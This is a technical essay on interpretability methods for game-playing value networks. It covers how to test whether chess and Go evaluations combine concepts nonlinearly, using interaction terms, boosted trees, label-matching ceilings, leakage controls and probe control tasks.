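Squaring a sum makes its terms interact, because (a + b)² = a² + b² + 2ab. In the Stockfish 12 code, a rook that can safely give check adds 1,084 to king danger and a knight that can do so adds 792. If the penalty were just the square of those points and nothing else contributed, the penalty for both together would be 1.95 times the sum of their separate penalties. The programmers relied on this interaction in 2018, when they added a measure of how closely enemy pieces bear on the king. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20180730-0626* (2018) described the main effect as a positive link between that measure and the information on checks and pins.

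Older tables had the same property. ChessProgramming.org's page *King Safety* includes one generated from a Stockfish formula. Its penalty is 18 hundredths of a pawn for an attack worth 10 units and 68 for one worth 20, nearly four times as much. From 61 units on, the penalty stays at 500. The page also advises programmers who use such tables to ignore attacks by only two pieces. This threshold is another effect that no weighted sum of attackers can express.

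#### Products inside the smaller terms

Less prominent labels contain products too. Stockfish 12 penalizes a bishop in proportion to the product of two numbers. The first is the number of its own side's pawns on squares of the bishop's color. The second is the number of blocked pawns on the central columns, plus one if no pawn protects the bishop. With five pawns on the bishop's color, two blocked central pawns and no pawn protecting the bishop, the product is 5 × 3 = 15 and the middlegame penalty is 45 points. If a pawn protects the bishop and no central pawn is blocked, the penalty is zero, however many pawns stand on the bishop's color. Similarly, the penalty for a rook trapped by its own king doubles if the king has lost the right to castle.

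A regression on the labels "bishops" and "rooks" does not show any of this. It would show up if a researcher replaced each label with the quantities that go into it. Raw piece counts and yes/no flags provide such quantities for part of the evaluation, and the fitted model then combines them.

Using only the difference in piece counts can also hide interactions that separate counts for each side would reveal. The AlphaZero piece-value regression uses the difference between the two sides for each piece type. Two bishops against one gives the same difference as one bishop against none, but under Romstad's rule the first advantage is worth 3.5 pawns and the second 3. With separate counts, the effect of the bishop pair falls in the nonlinear part of the variance, where a tree can find it. With differences alone, positions with different values can have the same labels, so most of the effect moves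 into the part that no model given those labels can explain. Differences also hide how much material remains, and with it the stage of the game. A researcher testing whether material values interact should therefore give every model the counts for both sides.

### What one piece is worth on different boards

The rules above record what programmers believed about chess. Tang, Davulcu and colleagues (2026), in *PAWN*, measured how much the value of a single piece varies with the rest of the board. They define the value of a piece x in a position P as

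value of x = E(P) − E(P without x)

where E is the evaluation of Stockfish 17 after a search 20 moves deep (counting each side's moves separately). If the evaluation were a sum of fixed amounts for each piece on each square, every other amount would cancel in the subtraction. A white knight on f3 would then have the same value in every position, and a model that knew only the type, color and square of a piece could predict its value perfectly.

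Tang and colleagues computed about 12.3 million piece values from 533,540 positions in 7,656 slow games between grandmasters from 2023. They built a second set of similar size from 6,925 games by former world champion Magnus Carlsen, including many fast ones. They assigned whole games to either training or validation, which limits leakage, but 6–8% of the validation positions still appear in training because games share openings.

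The baselines are small neural networks that receive only the piece's type, color and square. The enhanced models also receive 512 numbers summarizing the whole board, produced by a separate network trained to compress the board and reconstruct it from the summary. The errors are averages in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn.

| Games | Best model without the board | Best model with the board | Reduction |
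|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters, 2023 | 77.99 | 65.45 | 16.1% |
| Carlsen | 83.19 | 72.67 | 12.6% |

Two positions with a black bishop on g7 show the difference. White pawns block the bishop in one position, while in the other it supports an attack along an open diagonal. The baseline values each bishop at 539 centipawns for Black. The enhanced model values the blocked bishop at 453 and the active one at 950. These are the model's predictions for two chosen positions, so they illustrate the effect but don't measure how common it is.

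The three baselines differ in size and inputs but score within one centipawn of each other. Tang and colleagues take this as a sign that more capacity cannot make up for missing context. In terms of the three-part split, the baselines would already be near the ceiling for their labels, and only new information could lower the error. This is plausible, but an appendix to the same paper weakens the inference. In an earlier version of the experiment on the 2023 games, the three baselines also agreed to within a third of a centipawn, at an error of about 132.5. Changing the loss function, target scaling and other training details then lowered the error to 78 with no new information. Agreement among models of different sizes can therefore reflect a shared flaw in the training, and fixing it here lowered the error over four times as much as adding the board summary did.

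The remaining improvement still favors context-dependent piece values and appears in both sets of games, but it is less clear how much of the dependence comes from interactions in chess itself. Since version 15.1, Stockfish has tied its evaluation to the chances of winning, drawing and losing, so losing more material changes the evaluation less for a side that is already losing. Tang and colleagues suggest that this is why their median values for a rook and a queen are only 3.77 and 5.14 pawns. The same flattening, a form of the link-function trap, would make a piece's value depend on the rest of the board even if the pieces' contributions were additive before the flattening.

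The target also depends on search. A piece can be valuable because removing it allows a winning capture several moves later, which the search finds whether or not the network's direct score reflects it. The study is therefore evidence about how a strong engine evaluates chess, and only indirect evidence about NNUE's own output. Recording the network's direct score before and after removing each piece, without search, would test the network itself. Tang and colleagues also note two limitations: removing one piece at a time does not show how two pieces affect each other's value, and the board summary omits which side is to move.

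### Linear in which labels?

Stockfish's handcrafted evaluation is perfectly linear in its 13 concepts, so it could serve as a positive control for the NNUE regression. It is far from linear in piece counts, attacked squares and possible checks, because the concepts contain products, squared terms and thresholds of those quantities.

The sign of the material score, which also causes mistakes in linear baselines, gives an extreme example of concepts combining nonlinearly. Suppose a network's score is proportional to the material lead of the side to move, and the labels are White's lead and whose turn it is. If White's leads and Black's balance out across the sample, and each side is equally likely to have the move whatever the material, a weighted sum of the two labels explains none of the variation in the score, but a model that can multiply them explains all of it. If the lead is measured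 from the point of view of the side to move, a weighted sum also explains all of it. With a similar relabeling, an apparently nonlinear representation in a network that plays Othello turned out to be linear.

Any evaluation is linear in its concept labels if those labels already include the right combination. The trivial example is a label that is the network's own score. A report that a value network combines concepts linearly should therefore list the labels and explain what each one already combines. It helps to compare a weighted sum with a richer model, such as a tree, first on Stockfish's handcrafted scores and then on the simpler quantities used to compute them. If the tree is more accurate only on the simpler quantities, it has probably recovered rules that Stockfish's programmers had already written into the handcrafted scores. If it is more accurate on both, the extra accuracy comes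 from something those rules lack, though the tree may have learned it from patterns in chess positions rather than from how the network computes its score.

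## Fitting interaction terms, trees and small networks

Researchers who suspect that concepts interact in a value network's evaluation can replace the weighted sum of concept labels with a more flexible model. The usual options, from least to most expressive, are a weighted sum that includes a few chosen products of labels, a sum of curves for single labels and surfaces for pairs, boosted trees, and small neural networks. Researchers should fit every model with the same labels, loss and link function as the original weighted sum, tune each one on validation positions, and test them all on the same separate set of positions.

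### Products of chosen concepts

The simplest extension adds products of labels to the weighted sum:

v̂ = tanh(b + Σ wᵢcᵢ + Σ wᵢⱼcᵢcⱼ)

where the second sum runs over the chosen pairs. The fitting procedure stays the same, because each product is just another column in the data. A product can represent an effect that changes in proportion to another label, such as a passed pawn that gains value as pieces leave the board. It cannot represent a threshold, such as an attack that matters only once a third piece joins it, unless the researcher makes the threshold a label.

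The number of pairs grows quickly with the number of concepts. The six scores in the AlphaZero regression form 15 pairs and Stockfish 14.1's 13 concepts form 78, but the 209 labels that McGrath and colleagues assembled form 21,736. Even if the products of those 21,736 pairs were useless, adding them to a least-squares fit to 100,000 positions would explain about 22% of the remaining variance in the training data by chance and raise the squared error on new positions by about 28%.

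The researcher can shorten the list of products using chess knowledge, or add an L1 penalty, which sets most weights to zero, and then refit the remaining products on fresh positions. Similarly, *Giraffe* (2015), a project to learn a chess evaluation, notes that few engines had an evaluation as extensive as Stockfish's, because so many parameters are hard to tune by hand.

The weights are easier to interpret if the researcher first subtracts the mean from each label. In the earlier example, the score was 0.05 × attack + 0.05 × queens + 0.30 × attack × queens. The 0.05 weight on the attack is the attack's effect when the queens are off the board. Centering changes this weight to 0.20, the attack's average effect over positions with and without queens, and leaves the model's predictions the same.

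A less obvious problem arises when every label is a difference between the two sides, as in the AlphaZero regression. If the side to move leads in both material and mobility, the product of the two differences might be +6. If the opponent leads by the same amounts instead, the product is still +6, although the score should roughly reverse. Products of two differences can therefore represent little besides changes in the value of having the move. Finding no gain from adding all 15 products to the AlphaZero regression would not show that the concepts don't interact. The useful products multiply a difference by something both sides share, such as the total material on the board.

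### Curves and pairwise surfaces

An additive model with pairwise terms replaces the weights with functions:

v̂ = tanh(b + Σ fᵢ(cᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(cᵢ, cⱼ))

Each fᵢ is a curve over one label, and each fᵢⱼ is a surface over two. A common way to fit the curves is with many small decision trees. The program takes the labels in turn, fits a small tree on one label to the current errors, and adds a fraction of that tree to the label's curve. When the curves stop improving, it looks for pairs of labels that predict the remaining errors and fits a surface to each of the best ten or twenty. The resulting model is called an explainable boosting machine.

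This model can represent thresholds, bends and any interaction between two labels. A chess player can also read it, since each curve can be shown as a plot and each surface as a heat map. For example, a surface for passed pawns and remaining material should rise as material falls.

The division between curves and surfaces is not unique, because part of a curve can move into any surface that includes the same label without changing a prediction. The researcher should therefore require each surface to average zero along both of its labels, so that it contains only what the curves cannot express.

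### R² by order of interaction

The order of an interaction is the number of labels that combine in it. To report R² by order, a researcher fits the weighted sum, then the curves, then the curves with pairwise surfaces, and then a model that allows interactions among three or more labels, and records each model's R² on the same test positions. Each model needs a complete refit, because the best curves change once surfaces are available.

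The earlier example with an attack, queens on the board and an unguarded king shows how to read the result. Its scores follow the formula

v = 0.05 × attack + 0.05 × queens + 0.60 × attack × queens × unguarded

If each label applies to half of the positions, independently of the others, the models reach these values:

| Model | R² | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| With all pairs | 0.88 | 0.35 |
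| With the triple | 1.00 | 0.12 |

The formula contains no product of exactly two labels, yet pairs add 0.35 to R² and the triple adds only 0.12. Most of the effect of a triple product can be predicted from its parts, because an attack with queens on is good on average across positions with and without a king guard. The R² added by each order therefore measures how much that order improves accuracy on a given set of positions, not how many products of that order the network calculates.

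The gains also need error bars. Positions from the same game are not independent, so the researcher should resample whole games, recompute both models' R² each time, and report the spread of the difference.

### Boosted trees

A boosted model is a sum of many small decision trees. The program starts from a constant, fits a tree to the errors, adds a fraction of the tree's prediction (often a tenth or less) to the model, and repeats until the validation error stops falling.

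Scores between -1 and 1 still need a link function here. It is convenient to rescale the score to p = (v + 1)/2 and train with the logistic loss that most boosting software provides. Because the logistic function of 2x equals (1 + tanh x)/2, the predicted score is then the tanh of half the sum of the trees.

The depth of the trees limits the order of interaction. A tree with a single test uses one label, so a sum of such trees amounts to one curve per label. With two levels, each path through a tree uses at most two labels, so the sum can include interactions between pairs of labels but not triples. Fitting models with depths of one, two, three and perhaps six gives R² for each maximum order of interaction without any special software. A random forest, which averages many deep trees fitted to resampled data, usually has no such limit.

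Several hundred trees are too many to read, so researchers usually summarize them with SHAP values, which use the Shapley method to divide each prediction among its inputs. Pálsson did this for Breakthrough, a game in which players race pawns to the far side of the board. He fitted boosted trees to saliency scores, which measure how much each piece influenced a network's evaluation. The inputs were features such as the piece's row and whether another piece supported it. For one saliency method, the row had an average SHAP magnitude of 0.75, twice that of the second-highest feature.

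A ranking like this hides interactions because SHAP splits their effect among the labels involved. In the two-label example above, a position with an attack and queens scores 0.40. Relative to a position with neither, SHAP gives each label 0.20, as it would for a model that added 0.20 for each. *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP* (2025) describes a method with the same limitation. It splits an engine's estimated probability of a white win into one contribution per piece, and these contributions add up to the prediction even if the engine does not combine the pieces additively.

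### Small neural networks

A small neural network should end in the same tanh as the baseline. A single hidden unit can create an interaction by clipping a sum at zero. For two yes/no labels, max(0, attack + queens − 1) is 1 when both apply and 0 otherwise, so one unit can fit the example exactly if the labels also connect directly to the output. For labels with many values, the same kind of unit produces a threshold.

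The researcher standardizes the labels, trains by gradient descent with a penalty on large weights, and stops when the validation error stops falling. Results vary with the random starting weights, so the researcher repeats the fit several times. A network with 13 concepts as inputs and 32 hidden units has 481 parameters. A network with 209 labels and 512 units has about 108,000, more than the number of positions in either the AlphaZero or the Stockfish regression.

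A general network is the hardest of these models to interpret because it can combine all its labels at once. One solution is to give each label or pair its own small network and add the outputs, which again gives a curve for each label and a surface for each pair. Another is to fit an additive model to the general network's predictions and report how much of their variance it reproduces.

### Labels that identify the position

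The main danger with the flexible models is that if the labels identify the position, R² can approach 1 given enough data, whatever the labels mean. Pálsson calls a surrogate model fully faithful if it reproduces the original model perfectly. By that standard, a regression that reconstructed the position from its labels and then evaluated it would be a perfect explanation, even though it would not show how the network uses concepts.

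A short list of labels does not prevent this. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) describes positions with ten top-level terms from Stockfish's middlegame evaluation, including mobility, threats and king safety. If each term can take 50 values, the ten terms allow about 10¹⁷ combinations. The number of distinct label vectors in the sample is therefore more informative than the number of labels. If 98% of the positions have a unique label vector, a high R² from a flexible model is weak evidence about the concepts.

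Labels that identify the position make a high R² possible, but the amount of data needed to reach it depends on how they organize the information. The piece on each square identifies the position completely. Yet when Poesia and Sampaio (2025), in *Programmatic Representation Learning with Language Models*, trained a random forest on this input with 200,000 positions, its predictions for 1,000 held-out positions had a correlation of only 0.31 with Stockfish's evaluation. That corresponds to an R² of at most about 0.10. Labels such as material and mobility already include some of the chess calculation, so a flexible model needs far less data to build a good evaluation from them. Fine-grained chess labels are therefore riskier than raw squares at the sample sizes researchers normally use.

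### A ceiling from matching labels

A simple check shows how much any function of the labels could explain, without fitting a model. The researcher finds pairs of different positions with identical labels and compares the network's scores, v and v′. The two scores have the same expected value, so the average squared difference between them is twice the variance of the score among positions with those labels. Half of the average squared difference therefore estimates the variance that no function of the labels can explain:

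ceiling on R² = 1 − ½ × mean of (v − v′)² / Var(v)

For example, if the total variance is 0.25 and the mean squared difference within matched pairs is 0.10, the unexplainable variance is half of that difference, 0.05. This is 20% of the total, so the ceiling is 0.80. If a weighted sum reaches 0.60 and a tree reaches 0.75 on the same positions, the tree has recovered 0.15 of the 0.20 that nonlinear effects could add. A tree that reached 0.85 would point to an error, such as training positions in the test set or matched pairs that don't represent the rest of the sample.

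The average has to give each position equal weight, not each pair. Suppose ten positions share one label vector and have identical scores, while two positions share another and their scores have a squared difference of 0.72. There are 46 pairs, so averaging over pairs gives an unexplainable variance of about 0.008. Weighting each group by its number of positions gives 0.06, nearly eight times as much. One correct way to do this is to compute the sample variance within each group, dividing by the group size minus one, and then average these variances, weighted by group size.

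Positions without a partner are a bigger problem. Positions with one are probably unusual, for example because they come from common openings or simple endgames, and their scores may vary less than those of complicated middlegames. The researcher should report what share of positions the check covers and use the total variance of those same positions. The researcher must first remove duplicate positions, because their score differences of zero raise the ceiling.

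Labels with many possible values rarely match exactly. Rounding them creates matches but also groups positions whose labels differ, so the result is a ceiling for the rounded labels and a lower bound on the ceiling for the original labels. Repeating the check with finer rounding shows the trend in the estimate, until too few matches remain.

### Positions from the same game

Consecutive positions in a game differ by one move, so their labels and scores are usually similar. If a researcher keeps every position and randomly assigns 80% of them to training, 96% of the test positions will have at least one immediate neighbor in the training set. A deep tree or a wide network can memorize individual positions, but a weighted sum has too few weights to do so. This leakage therefore inflates the measured advantage of nonlinear probes over linear ones.

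Sparse sampling reduces the problem. If the training set averages one position per game, as in the AlphaZero regression, and games have about 80 positions, only about 5% of the test positions would have a training position within two moves, counting each side's moves separately.

The safest method is to assign each whole game to either training or test, then delete any test position that also occurs in training. Tang and colleagues compared a split by game with a random split of individual piece values. Each position had about 23 piece values, so with the random split nearly every validation position also appeared in training.

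Splitting the data by game instead of at random hardly changed the results. The networks that received a summary of the board averaged about 1.5 centipawns less validation error with the split by game, although reducing leakage should have raised it. The best of them beat the best network without the board by 8.8 centipawns under the random split and 9.8 under the split by game. Training error rose for seven of the nine networks that received the summary, which fits the idea that they had been memorizing positions.

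This does not show that leakage is harmless in general. Tang and colleagues ran the test with an early training recipe that gave errors above 120 centipawns, and a better-fitting network might gain more from memorization. It is also unclear which games they used. They say they used a small set of Magnus Carlsen's games, but their random-split figures are identical to those they report elsewhere for grandmaster games from 2023.

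### Learning curves and unseen combinations

A learning curve shows R² on a fixed test set as the training sample grows, for example from 1,000 positions to 3,000 to 10,000. A weighted sum levels off early. If the concepts combine through a few simple interactions, a model with pairwise terms should level off soon after. A flexible model that is still improving at the largest sample has more to learn, possibly about chess in general. The size of its lead then depends on how much data the researcher collected, and the report should say so.

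The test set has to stay the same when comparing models. Tang and colleagues got a best validation error of 59.7 centipawns with 1.4 million piece values from Carlsen's slow games, but 72.7 with 11.7 million values from a larger collection of his games and an improved training recipe. The error probably rose because the larger collection includes very fast games, whose positions are less conventional and harder to predict, and not because the extra data made the model worse.

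A plateau is also hard to interpret. Poesia and Sampaio saw negligible gains from training their random forests on more than 200,000 positions. The features may have contained no more useful information, or the forest may have been unable to combine them any better. Comparing the plateau with the ceiling from matching labels helps distinguish these possibilities.

Another test leaves certain combinations of concepts out of the training data and uses them for testing. The result depends on which combinations are left out. In the three-label example, suppose the researcher removes every position that has an attack, queens and an unguarded king. The formula 0.05 × attack + 0.05 × queens fits the other seven combinations perfectly, so a reasonable model will predict 0.10 for the missing one, while the network's score is 0.70. The error shows that the three concepts interact, but no model could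 have learned this from the training data. A fairer test of a fitted interaction changes other features of the positions instead. For example, the researcher can fit the interaction between attacks and queens on positions from some openings and test it on positions from others.

Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, apply a demanding version of this idea to yes/no chess rules called motifs. Language models write the motifs as short programs that should be true after Stockfish's best move and false after a weaker one. Some test positions come from the best move's line but include a later mistake that loses the advantage, and they look much like the good positions. In one example, the rule "Black has a pawn on d6" separated the original good and bad positions but was also true after the mistake.

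Each motif's score is the lowest of its accuracies on good positions, bad positions and these lookalikes, so a rule that is always true gets zero. When Press and Golubev asked eight language models for motifs, the average scores ranged from 0.03 to 0.17. When each model instead chose from a set of motifs it had built up and tested on 200,000 positions, the averages rose to between 0.17 and 0.30. The same test could be applied to a value regression, using pairs of similar positions whose network scores differ. A regression that predicts nearly the same score for both positions has learned what is typical of that kind of position but not what makes the two scores differ.

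### Published fits to engine evaluations

No study appears to have compared linear and nonlinear value regressions on AlphaZero or Leela, and the published regression on Stockfish's network uses only a weighted sum. The closest work fits other models to Stockfish's evaluations.

Poesia and Sampaio had language models write up to 1,000 features as short programs, such as total piece value and a measure of how close passed pawns are to promotion. They then trained a random forest of 500 trees, each up to 50 levels deep, to predict Stockfish's evaluation, converted to a probability of winning. In the method that worked best, the language model proposed new features for whichever group of positions a growing tree predicted worst. They also trained a transformer with 270 million parameters directly on the positions. The third column shows the squared correlation with Stockfish's evaluation, which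 is the highest R² the model could have.

| Model | Training positions | Squared correlation | Chooses Stockfish's best move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest on raw squares | 200,000 | 0.09 | 14.5% |
| Forest on features by GPT-4o mini | 200,000 | 0.65 | 17.2% |
| Forest on features by GPT-5 mini | 200,000 | 0.62 | 33.5% |
| Transformer on positions | 50 million | 0.63 | 30.3% |

With only 1,000 test positions, the last three squared correlations are too close to rank, but the models clearly differ in how well they choose moves. Picking moves at random would match Stockfish 11.4% of the time, so the forest with the highest correlation is barely better than chance, while the forest with slightly lower correlation is almost twice as good as the one above it in the table. Most of the variation in scores probably comes from large differences, such as who has more material, but choosing a move means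 comparing similar positions. A value regression can have a good R² and still miss the finer distinctions in the network's evaluation. A test for this is whether the regression ranks the positions after each legal move in the same order as the network.

Poesia and Sampaio's main experiments don't compare the trees with a weighted sum of the same features, so the results don't show how much the trees gained from interactions. The target is Stockfish's evaluation, not the direct output of one network. The forest's success is evidence that trees can learn to evaluate chess positions fairly well from human-readable features, and a study of interactions has to rule out this alternative explanation.

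Press and Golubev fitted a linear model instead. For each set of ten motifs, they fitted one weight per motif to Stockfish's evaluations of 200,000 positions. They then checked how often the model preferred the continuation after Stockfish's best move to one after a weaker move. Sets of motifs that generalized better also agreed with Stockfish more often, with a correlation of 0.66. Although the model is linear, many of its inputs already contain interactions. For instance, 19 of the 20 motifs that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 wrote combine several chess ideas.

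R² would also be misleading on their training positions. Half of them had evaluations between +125 and +250 centipawns, and the other half between −250 and −125. If the evaluations were spread evenly within each range, knowing only which side was ahead would explain 96% of the variance. Comparing continuations, as Press and Golubev did, avoids this problem.

### Interactions between stones in Go

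The most detailed analysis of interactions in a game-playing value network comes from Go and uses stones as inputs instead of concepts. In *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game and Let People Learn*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2023) studied KataGo, a strong open-source Go program. They chose ten stones on a board, five of each color, and held the others fixed. They then removed every possible subset of the ten, which gave 1,024 boards, and recorded the value network's log-odds of a white win on each.

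The interaction effect of a set of stones S is

I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(T)

where the sum runs over all subsets T of S, |S| is the number of stones in S, and v(T) is the network's score when only the stones in T remain from S and the rest of the ten are gone. For two stones, this is the score with both, minus the scores with each one alone, plus the score with neither. Applied to the attack and queens example, it gives 0.40 − 0.05 − 0.05 + 0 = 0.30, the weight of the product. Zhou and colleagues also allowed effects that appear when at least one stone in a set is present, and they chose the division between the two kinds that made the total size of all effects as small as possible.

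Between 80% and 85% of the effects were close to zero in the first version of the method, and more than 90% were small in the revised version, which left about 100 to 250 important interactions per board. This suggests that the network's response to removing stones has a fairly simple structure. However, the method has about 2,000 possible effects to reproduce 1,024 scores, so a close match on those boards is guaranteed and doesn't show how well the method works on new ones. The fitting procedure also favors sparse solutions. Zhou and colleagues worked with professional players to interpret the shapes that appeared in many interactions. The players could make sense of some shapes but were puzzled by others.

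Zhou and colleagues' correction for lopsided boards matters for chess regressions too. At first, most of the important interactions they found involved many stones at once. They traced this to saturation. When one side had far more stones, removing another changed the score less than on a balanced board, even though they had already converted the probability to log-odds. They attribute the saturation to training data in which the two sides nearly always have similar numbers of stones. Subtracting a fitted average for each difference in stone count made the high-order interactions much weaker. Undoing the network's final curve may therefore not remove all of the saturation, which is another reason to fit a free curve before counting interactions in chess.

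The calculation does not transfer directly to concept labels. A researcher can remove a single stone from a Go board, but cannot remove king safety from a chess position without moving pieces that also affect mobility and threats.

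## Control tasks, selectivity and how powerful a probe may be

When a tree or a small network predicts a value network's score better than a weighted sum does, the extra accuracy may come from the flexible model's own learning. Researchers who probe language models addressed the same problem with control tasks, which use made-up labels that a probe can learn only by memorising them. The probe's score on those labels estimates what it can do by itself.

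### Random tags for words

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, probed ELMo, a language model that turns each word of a sentence into a list of numbers. In one task, the probe used only a word's numbers to assign it one of 45 part-of-speech tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb.

The control task assigns each distinct word a random tag, drawn with roughly the same frequencies as the real tags, and the word keeps that tag wherever it occurs. "Dog" might be tagged as a preposition in every sentence. Knowledge of grammar doesn't help, but a probe that can identify a word and remember its tag will also be right when the word appears in new sentences. The best possible accuracy is the share of test words that also occurred in training, plus whatever guessing adds on the rest.

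Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. Rounding affects the last digit of one difference in the table. The multilayer probes in this table had 1,000 units in each hidden layer.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers | 97.3% | 93.2% | 4.2 |

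Adding a hidden layer to the probe raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and by more than 21 points on the random ones. Hewitt and Liang conclude that the probe's greater expressivity may explain the small gain on the real task.

In their second, harder task, the probe had to pick the word that each word depends on grammatically, as an adjective depends on its noun. In the control version, each distinct word followed one randomly chosen rule and always pointed to itself, the first word or the last word. A bilinear probe, which multiplies the numbers for two words together with learned weights, scored 89.0% on the real task and 82.4% on the control, a selectivity of 6.6. (The paper's text gives 16.7, but its table assigns that figure to a run with dropout, a training method that randomly switches off some of the numbers.) A probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% and 93.0%, so its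 selectivity was slightly negative. A probe with two scored 93.9% and 92.0%.

Here the multilayer probes had an advantage of three to five points. Hewitt and Liang accept that a bilinear probe probably cannot extract all the information about sentence structure. When selectivity is low, a better score could therefore come from memorisation or from information that a simpler probe cannot extract, and the score alone cannot show which.

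A smaller probe often solved the problem. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered accuracy on the real tags by 0.1 points and raised selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6. Training on fewer sentences and penalising large weights also helped with the tags. Dropout, the most popular remedy at the time, mostly did not. Anyone fitting a small network to chess concepts can run the same test by reporting results for several widths. If 10 hidden units do as well as 1,000, the extra units only add capacity to memorise.

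### AlphaZero's two controls

McGrath and colleagues ran two controls alongside their concept probes, but neither measures a probe's power to memorise in this way. In the first, they trained the same probe on AlphaZero's raw input. If a concept is easier to predict from a later layer than from the input, the network has re-encoded the board in a form that suits this kind of probe.

The comparison between the input and the fifth block isn't quite even, because the input consists of 8 × 8 × 119 = 7,616 numbers and each block produces 16,384. McGrath and colleagues note that even an untrained network spreads the input over many more dimensions. A weighted sum of more numbers can express more functions of the board, so a probe could do better on the fifth block than on the input even if the network had learned nothing.

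The second control replaces each concept label with a random number drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. McGrath and colleagues use it to check that a good score depends on the particular concept and not on how easily a probe can separate arbitrary points. They had already removed duplicate positions, so no test position appears in the training set, and each position is like a word that occurs only once in Hewitt and Liang's setup. Memorizing the training labels therefore doesn't help on the test set, and no probe of any size can predict the random numbers there. The best possible R² is 0, which a probe gets by always predicting the mean.

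This control detects overfitting. A linear probe with 16,384 weights, fitted to 100,000 positions without a penalty on the weights, would explain about 16% of the variance of the random numbers in its training set and have an R² of about −0.20 on new positions. A probe that gave each new position the random number of the most similar training position would have an R² of about −1. A result close to 0 shows that the penalty is preventing overfitting, and a result clearly above 0 would suggest a leak between the training and test sets.

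But a linear probe and a huge neural network can both score 0 on this test if the researcher penalises them enough, so the test cannot rank probes by their power to memorise. Ranking them this way requires random labels that belong to something that recurs.

McGrath and colleagues also rely on comparisons between layers. They train every probe in the same way on the same human games, so any difference between two layers must come from AlphaZero's representations, but it need not concern the concept. ELMo has two layers above its basic word vectors, and a linear probe tags 97.2% of words correctly from the first and 96.6% from the second. The first layer therefore seems to represent grammar better, but selectivity is higher for the second, at 31.4 compared with 26.0. Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which helps with tagging because a word's identity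 is a strong clue to its tag. An early layer of a chess network could likewise score well on a concept because the pieces' squares are easier to read there.

### Control labels for chess positions

The controls described here adapt Hewitt and Liang's method to chess. They require parts of a position that recur in new positions, as words recur in new sentences. Three candidates are the pawn skeleton (the arrangement of all the pawns), the kings' squares, and the material balance (how many pieces of each kind each side has).

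The researcher lists every pawn skeleton in the data, draws a random value for each from the real concept's distribution, and assigns that value to every position with that skeleton. The researcher then trains the same probe, with the same settings and activations, to predict these values. For both the control task and the real concept, training and test positions should come from different games.

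The control score should be reported with the highest score that memorisation could achieve. If 70% of the test positions have a skeleton that also occurs in the training set, a perfect lookup table gets an R² of about 0.70. A probe that reaches 0.63 has achieved 90% of that maximum, so reporting only the 0.63 would understate its power to memorise.

The square of one king is a poor basis for a control task. AlphaZero's input contains a grid with a 1 on that square and 0 elsewhere, so a weighted sum of the grid can reproduce a random label for each of the 64 squares exactly. Every probe would score close to 1 unless its regularization penalty was too strong.

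The pair of king squares makes a much better control task. Kings may not stand next to each other, which leaves 3,612 possible pairs. If each pair has its own random value and all pairs are equally common, a weighted sum with one weight for each king's square explains only about 126/3,611 of the variance, or 3.5%. Explaining the rest requires combining the two squares, which a large enough hidden layer can learn to do. In real games, most kings castle and stand on a few squares, so the linear share will be higher, and the researcher should measure it on the raw input.

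The opposite split, which puts all positions with a given skeleton in either the training set or the test set, is also useful. No probe can then predict the random labels in the test set, but a probe that has learned a general rule for the real concept should keep most of its score. A large drop on unseen skeletons suggests that the probe relied on familiar structures. Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, used a similar split when they trained small language models to play tic-tac-toe, keeping all rotations and reflections of a board on the same side so that a model could not benefit from having seen a test board's mirror image.

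### Matched labels for value regressions

For a value regression, the control has to replace the concept labels and keep the network's score as the target. The control labels must carry information about the position but have no meaning as chess concepts. Shuffling the concept labels among positions would not work, because it would destroy all their information about the board. Every model would then score about 0, and the test would again detect only overfitting.

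A control task for chess can pair each real label with a recurring feature from a similar part of the board. King safety could be paired with the king's square and the pawns around it, passed pawns with the pawn skeleton, and material with the piece counts. Each feature gets a random value from the real label's distribution. If the real label is the difference between the two sides, the researcher draws a value for each side's feature and subtracts one from the other.

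The control labels must also match the real ones in how precisely they identify a position. Real labels overlap, since a side with more material usually has more mobility too, and independent random labels overlap less. Thirteen control labels may therefore distinguish more positions than the thirteen real ones, which would give a flexible model more information to use. The researcher should compare the two sets on the number of distinct label vectors and on the R² ceiling set by positions with identical labels, and use coarser features if the control labels are too precise. The result also depends on the random draw, so the whole procedure is worth repeating ten or twenty times.

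Suppose a weighted sum and a set of boosted trees give the invented R² values in this table. The control rows show two possible results of the same experiment.

| Input labels | Weighted sum | Trees | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real concepts | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| Control labels, first result | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Control labels, second result | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

The weighted sum can score above 0 on the control labels because some of the random values happen to be higher for material or pawn structures that tend to win.

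In the first result, the trees gain almost as much from meaningless labels as from real ones. They can apparently use any labels that describe the board to sort positions into types and learn how good each type is. The gain of 0.20 is therefore weak evidence that mobility, king safety and the other concepts interact, though they still might.

In the second result, the trees gain almost nothing from the control labels, so they need the real concepts to improve on the weighted sum. This supports the claim that the network's score depends nonlinearly on those concepts.

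Selectivity leads to the same conclusion. The weighted sum has a selectivity of 0.45, and the trees have 0.47 in the first case and 0.63 in the second, so the trees' advantage after subtracting the control is 0.02 or 0.18. This subtraction is rough because the weighted sum leaves less variance unexplained on the real labels than on the control labels. On the real labels, the trees remove 0.20 of the remaining 0.45, or 44%. On the control labels in the first case, they remove 0.18 of the remaining 0.90, or 20%. By that measure, the trees gain more on the real concepts even in the first case. A report should give all four R² values so that readers can make both comparisons.

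The second result also has an alternative explanation, which is that the control could be too hard at that sample size. More mobility is usually better, so a tree can learn a lot about real mobility from a few splits along its scale. Random values have no such order, so the tree needs a separate branch for nearly every one. Fitting both sets of labels on increasing numbers of positions would show whether the gain on the control labels is still growing.

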